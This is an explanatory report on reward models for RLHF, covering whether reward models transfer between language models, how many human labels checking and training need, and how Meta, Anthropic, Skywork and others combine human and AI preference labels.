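Developers replace their language models every few months and would like to keep the same reward model. A high benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a reward model will train a particular language model.

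Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to find the one good response among four. They scored 113 reward models on it and had each pick the best of 16 answers that a Tülu 3 model had written to questions in mathematics, code and other subjects. Benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers picked.

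Benchmark scores no longer predicted results well when the reward models were used for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same Tülu 3 model, which started at an average of 54.1 on nine tests, with each of 17 of the reward models. Reward models built from the Tülu line and trained on similar prompts raised that average to about 60, whether they scored 50 or 68 on the benchmark. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often scored higher on the benchmark but gave much worse results, and many of them barely helped, even though both lines descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. A mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and those used in reinforcement learning also hurt results.

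Best-of-$n$ sampling is probably less sensitive to a reward model's errors because it changes the language model's outputs less. Choosing the best of 16 answers shifts their distribution by at most $\ln 16-15/16\approx1.8$, measured by the same $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ that appears in the RLHF objective. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and in their study of over-optimisation, Stiennon and colleagues trained one summariser until its divergence reached 250. As the divergence grows, the language model produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and a reward model with a different training history may misjudge them in different ways.

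Other work also gives reason to distrust benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse language models. In the POLAR experiments, reward models with and without pretraining scored similarly on preference tests, but the language models trained with them differed widely in quality.

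The finding about ancestry is less certain. Dou and colleagues used five conventional reward models to train four language models. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the reward model and language model came from different families, and the language model improved in 13 of those 15. For Llama 3.1 8B, a reward model from the Llama family raised the average score from 47.4 to 49.2, while larger ones from the Gemma and Qwen families raised it to 49.4 and 49.6. The difference in size may hide an effect of family. A reward model from a different family evidently doesn't always fail, but a developer can't tell in advance whether it will.

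Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model rather than reuse the trained model. Developers would build a new reward model from the new language model and train it on the old labels, which takes computing time but no new annotation. The choice of starting model matters a great deal, because *RewardUQ* found that size and initialisation affected reward models more than the other design choices it compared.

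Old labels also become outdated, though more slowly, because they compare responses from earlier models. Wu and colleagues note that developers should ideally collect fresh labels from time to time to guard against over-optimisation. Online collection provides fresh labels continuously.

### What is left after checking

A developer who reuses a reward model on a new task needs labels to check whether it still agrees with people. Suppose the task would need 10,000 labels if the developer started from scratch.

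First, people judge 900 pairs from the new task. If the reward model agrees with them about 70% of the time, 900 pairs are enough to measure that rate to within 3 points. Two people should judge each pair, for a total of 1,800 labels, to show how often people agree with each other. A reward model that agrees with people 66% of the time is excellent if they agree with each other 67% of the time, but poor if they agree 85% of the time.

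The Vietnamese reward model and RewardBench 2 both show that accuracy on pairs isn't enough. So the developer trains the language model with the old reward model and has people compare 1,000 of its new answers with its old ones. These comparisons measure the win rate to within about 3 points and bring the total to 2,800 labels.

If reuse fails, the 900 pairs and the 1,000 comparisons can still be used to train a new reward model, and only the 900 second opinions are wasted.

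| Outcome | Labels bought | Saving against 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse works | 2,800 | 7,200 |
| Reuse fails | 10,900 | −900 |

Reusing a reward model is worth trying if the chance of success is above 11%, because success saves 7,200 labels and failure wastes 900, and $0.11\times7{,}200$ is about equal to $0.89\times900$. At a 50% chance of success, the expected saving is 3,150 labels, or roughly a third. The actual saving is somewhat larger, because a new reward model would need testing too.

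If a small task needs only 2,000 labels, the full check would use more labels than it could save. Checking only 200 pairs would leave a margin of error of about 6 points, wide enough to hide the gap between the two Reddit-trained reward models on news. It is usually better to use the labels to fine-tune the old reward model, because its head start helps most on small tasks.

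## What developers report from training real models

Developers have trained real models with rankings, with other projects' labels and with AI labellers. Their reports rarely mention formal rules for selecting which pairs to label. None of the papers below compares selected pairs with random ones when paid annotators label both, so none measures how much selection saves. The papers do report the gains from adding more human labels, and one project tested what happens when no people take part.

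### What more human labels add

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of labels added about 1.1 points of accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. At those rates, a developer with 64,000 labels would have to roughly triple them, adding about 135,000, to gain as much accuracy as from doubling the model's size.

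When each doubling of the labels adds the same amount of accuracy, each point takes more labels than the last. A developer with 8,000 labels would need about 7,000 more to gain one point, and a developer with 64,000 would need about 56,000 more. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar pattern at Anthropic, where accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels. Meta collected far more labels, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that its reward models' accuracy still hadn't levelled off with 1.4 million comparisons.

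At the slow rate of growth that Stiennon and colleagues found, a data efficiency gain of 2 adds the same 1.1 points at any scale, but it saves 4,000 labels in a project of 8,000 and 700,000 in one of 1.4 million. A developer can also save labels without a label-saving method. Discarding 90% of them at random would lower the result by about 3.7 points. A method that uses a tenth of the labels and falls about four points short of the full result is therefore no better than discarding labels at random. If returns were completely flat, the developer should buy fewer labels.

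The growth is slow partly because people often see little difference between the responses. Meta's annotators graded how much better the preferred response was. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models, each tested on its own kind of data.

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
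| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| All pairs | 63.2 | 64.5 |

Near-ties became more common in later batches. As a model improves, its weaker responses disappear and the remaining ones are harder to tell apart. A developer who keeps collecting labels on new versions of a model will therefore get many near-ties from random pairs, so a rule that seeks them out adds less. Meta's researchers thought that accuracy on clearly different responses mattered most for improving the language model.

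### Flat returns to prompts

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes training GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, with reinforcement learning on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward model's scores for GLM4-9B's responses rose steadily throughout, but the language model's results on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then barely moved. The added data were prompts, and no annotator takes part in this stage, so the plateau doesn't show that human labels have stopped helping.

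More data did help the reward model. Hou and colleagues tested this with 11,000 mathematics questions and labels that recorded whether each solution was correct. They measured how well the reward model picked the best of 4 or 64 new solutions. It improved with more questions and with more solutions per question, but new questions helped more. With 55,000 solutions in total, five solutions to every question gave better results than 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions. If preference labels behave similarly, spending the whole budget on long rankings of a few prompts may be a poor choice.

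Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limit the later stage. They advise developers to collect as much varied data as possible for the reward model and to use a moderate number of good prompts for reinforcement learning. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points towards using fewer, better prompts. In that study, raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the trained model worse.

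A better reward model may improve the language model only slightly. Hou and colleagues started with a language model that averaged 50.7 over five tests. Training it with a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised the average to 52.3, and using a 32-billion-parameter one instead raised it to 53.5. On AlignBench, which they used to test general preferences, the smaller reward model did better. They suggest that the larger one had fitted noise in the human labels.

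### Labels on the latest model

Anthropic and Meta both used repeated collection. At Anthropic, crowdworkers held conversations with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and chose the better of two responses at each turn. When their task was to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues collected the data in three parts:

- The first part came from the initial models.
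- For the second, an early reward model screened the responses and passed on those it scored highly.
- The third came from models trained with RLHF, which the researchers replaced about once a week.

The screening in the second part is a simple form of active selection, used to find good responses instead of uncertain comparisons. The weekly updates supplied high-quality responses that the earlier data had lacked, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models. Bai and colleagues also ran an experiment with dataset size held fixed, to check that the improvement didn't come merely from having more labels.

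That experiment is the closest these reports come to a test with paid annotators, because people both supplied the labels and judged the models. But it measures the value of fresh responses, not of choosing among them. It also shows an improvement at a fixed number of labels, but not how many old labels would have matched it.

Meta collected its comparisons in 14 weekly batches of about 100,000 each. Before each new round of training, the researchers gathered labels on the latest version of the model.

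They also used the annotators' grades in training, by subtracting a margin $m$ from the score gap in the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

The margin is larger when the annotator saw a bigger difference between the two responses. With a score gap of 1 and no margin, the label pushes the scores apart with strength 0.27. A margin of 1 raises this to 0.5, so the model widens the gap for longer. The change improved the helpfulness model, especially on pairs with a clear difference. Kaufmann and colleagues later used similar grades on another dataset and got a gain small enough to be due to chance.

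Meta also used about 1.5 million public comparisons from other projects, two thirds of them from Stack Exchange, to help train its first reward models while its own labels were still arriving. The researchers kept public data in the final mixture because they saw no harm from it and hoped it would make the reward models harder to exploit. They don't say how many new labels the public data replaced.

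Public reward models matched the preferences of Meta's annotators less often than Meta's own models did. One from the Open Assistant project agreed with the annotators on 53.8% of the helpfulness pairs, barely better than guessing, although its small size may partly explain this. GPT-4, which had no training on these labels, agreed on 58.6%, compared with 63.2% for Meta's helpfulness model.

Frequent updates can make it harder to control label quality. The earlier OpenAI project whose annotators favoured copied text had collected its labels while the model was training. Stiennon and colleagues switched to large batches, trained the annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Annotators then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The better labels took thousands of hours of annotators'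 time.

### How Skywork divided the labelling

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, which describes eight reward models from the company Skywork AI, gives the most detailed recent account of combining human and AI labels. The company's researchers started with 40 million public preference pairs, most of them written by language models, and kept 26 million. People checked a small part of the data, and AI models used those checks as a guide when judging the rest.

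The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs:

1. AI models describe each pair. They note the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is and what a good response needs.
2. People label some of the pairs and correct the descriptions. They can use search engines and AI models, but must make the final decision themselves.
3. The researchers train a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-labelled ones.
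4. For each human-labelled pair, a program looks for similar pairs in the unchecked data. It takes eight if the reward model got the human-labelled pair wrong. If the model was right with probability $p$, it takes $8(1-p)$, rounded up.
5. Several AI models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and the system combines their answers.

A correct prediction at 60% therefore adds four new pairs, and one at 90% adds a single pair. This is a form of active selection, but the chosen pairs go to AI labellers. The method uses human labels to find where the reward model fails, then concentrates the cheaper AI labels on those areas. Routing systems, by contrast, usually send the doubtful cases to people.

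The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and used no new human labels. The best reward model from the first stage checked the existing labels, and AI models re-evaluated the labels that conflicted with its predictions. A second reward model, trained only on the human-labelled pairs, provided another check.

The number of human labels is uncertain. The researchers put it at fewer than 500,000, but they also say that a team of fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which comes to only about 80,000 to 120,000. At their estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents per label, the smaller total would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000. That excludes unpaid labelling by some of the researchers. By this smaller count, people labelled less than half a per cent of the final dataset.

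### What the people contributed

To isolate the human contribution, the researchers repeated the eight rounds with only AI models and reward models checking the labels. The table gives average scores on reward model benchmarks after the last round. "Reversed" means the researchers also trained on the rejected pairs, with their labels swapped.

| Who checked the labels | Rejected pairs left out | Rejected pairs reversed |
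|---|---|---|
| AI and reward models | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| AI and reward models, guided by people | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The score was 72.2 with the original labels and no checking. Human guidance added 4.8 points when rejected pairs were left out and 8.5 when they were reversed. Reversing labels helped only in the guided run, probably because its checks were more often right. In a separate test, people agreed with 92% of the reversals made by the two Skywork reward models together, but with only 60% of those made by two older public models.

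The word "human" covers a lot of machine help here, as a smaller experiment on the first round showed:

| How people labelled the pairs | Score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| Saw only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also saw the AI-written descriptions | 72.1 |
| Also used search engines and AI models | 74.2 |

Ordinary preference labels (the second row) added only 0.4 points. Each group of labels covered different pairs, and the researchers had found that the choice of pairs alone could change the score by up to 0.6, so the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary labels helped at all. It gives much better evidence that equipping annotators with tools helps, and tools may be a good use of money that a developer would otherwise spend on more labels.

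Newer AI models may also need less human guidance. The researchers combined all the project's AI labellers, including some of the strongest models of the time, into one judge and tested it on the same benchmarks. It averaged 86.0, about the same as the main 8-billion-parameter reward model and below the 88.6 of an experimental version that also used the reversed pairs. The judge beat the experimental model on a test where answers are right or wrong (89.6 to 87.2) but was worse at predicting the choices of Chatbot Arena users (75.7 to 79.8), which suggests that human labels contributed most on matters of taste.

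The finished reward models were useful for training as well as for benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four tests after training with the best of them, compared with 34.4 after training with an older, larger Skywork reward model.

None of this shows how many human labels the project needed. The main comparison removes all human input, and the researchers didn't try half or a tenth as much. They also didn't compare their search for the reward model's weak spots with a random sample of the same size.

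### What developers use now

Outsiders can't tell how much human preference data goes into the newest models. Lambert wrote in September 2026 that the balance between human and AI labels is unknown, and that no open model comes with both all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. NVIDIA has published more than most developers. Its Nemotron models combine human preferences bought from Scale AI with AI feedback. For Olmo 3, Ai2 mixed pairs judged by GPT with unjudged pairs.

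Developers also have several ways to avoid human preference labels altogether. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and still uses, an AI model judges which of two responses better follows a written principle. People write the principles, and the model can use them to label as many pairs as the developer wants.

A newer method gives each prompt its own list of criteria, called a rubric. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five mysterious artefacts from different cultures. The rubric requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and clear, engaging writing. An AI judge checks a response against the rubric, and the result is the reward. Another AI model often writes the rubric, so people may not have to judge any individual response.

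Developers can label some preference pairs without a judge. If a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g", a developer can have a model answer both with and without that instruction, then label the poem that follows the instruction as preferred. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct answer with a wrong one and label the correct one as preferred.

These methods work best when someone can state in advance what a good answer requires. Lambert describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as consistent but biased. He recommends starting with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human data eventually. He says companies still tend to see their human data as a major competitive advantage, which gives them a reason not to publish the details.

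### Why the reports can't put a number on the saving

Developers change many things at once because they are trying to improve the model rather than run a controlled experiment. Between the first and fifth versions of Llama 2's chat model, Meta added labels, collected them on newer responses, improved the reward models and gathered more prompts. It also changed how it reused earlier responses and added a second training algorithm. The model improved, but nobody can say how much each change contributed.

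A proper baseline is also expensive. Suppose a selection rule cuts the labels a project needs from 100,000 to 50,000. To prove this, the developer would have to buy both sets, and those 150,000 labels would cost more than the 100,000 needed without the rule. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to compare their labels with an equal amount of human-written summaries, but they also dropped the comparison because of the cost.

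Developers rarely publish what they pay for labels. Without prices, labelling times and the number of discarded labels, readers can't work out how much money a smaller dataset saves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* also notes that technical reports often justify decisions about annotators only in part, or not at all.

Developers who label in weekly batches could measure the effect of selection without buying extra labels by choosing half of each batch with the selection rule and half at random, then training a separate reward model on each half. The real model would still use all the labels. Meta already set aside 1,000 comparisons per batch for testing. Over 14 batches, the standard error on each reward model's accuracy would be about 0.4 points, just precise enough to detect the 1.1 points that Stiennon and colleagues gained by doubling their labels.
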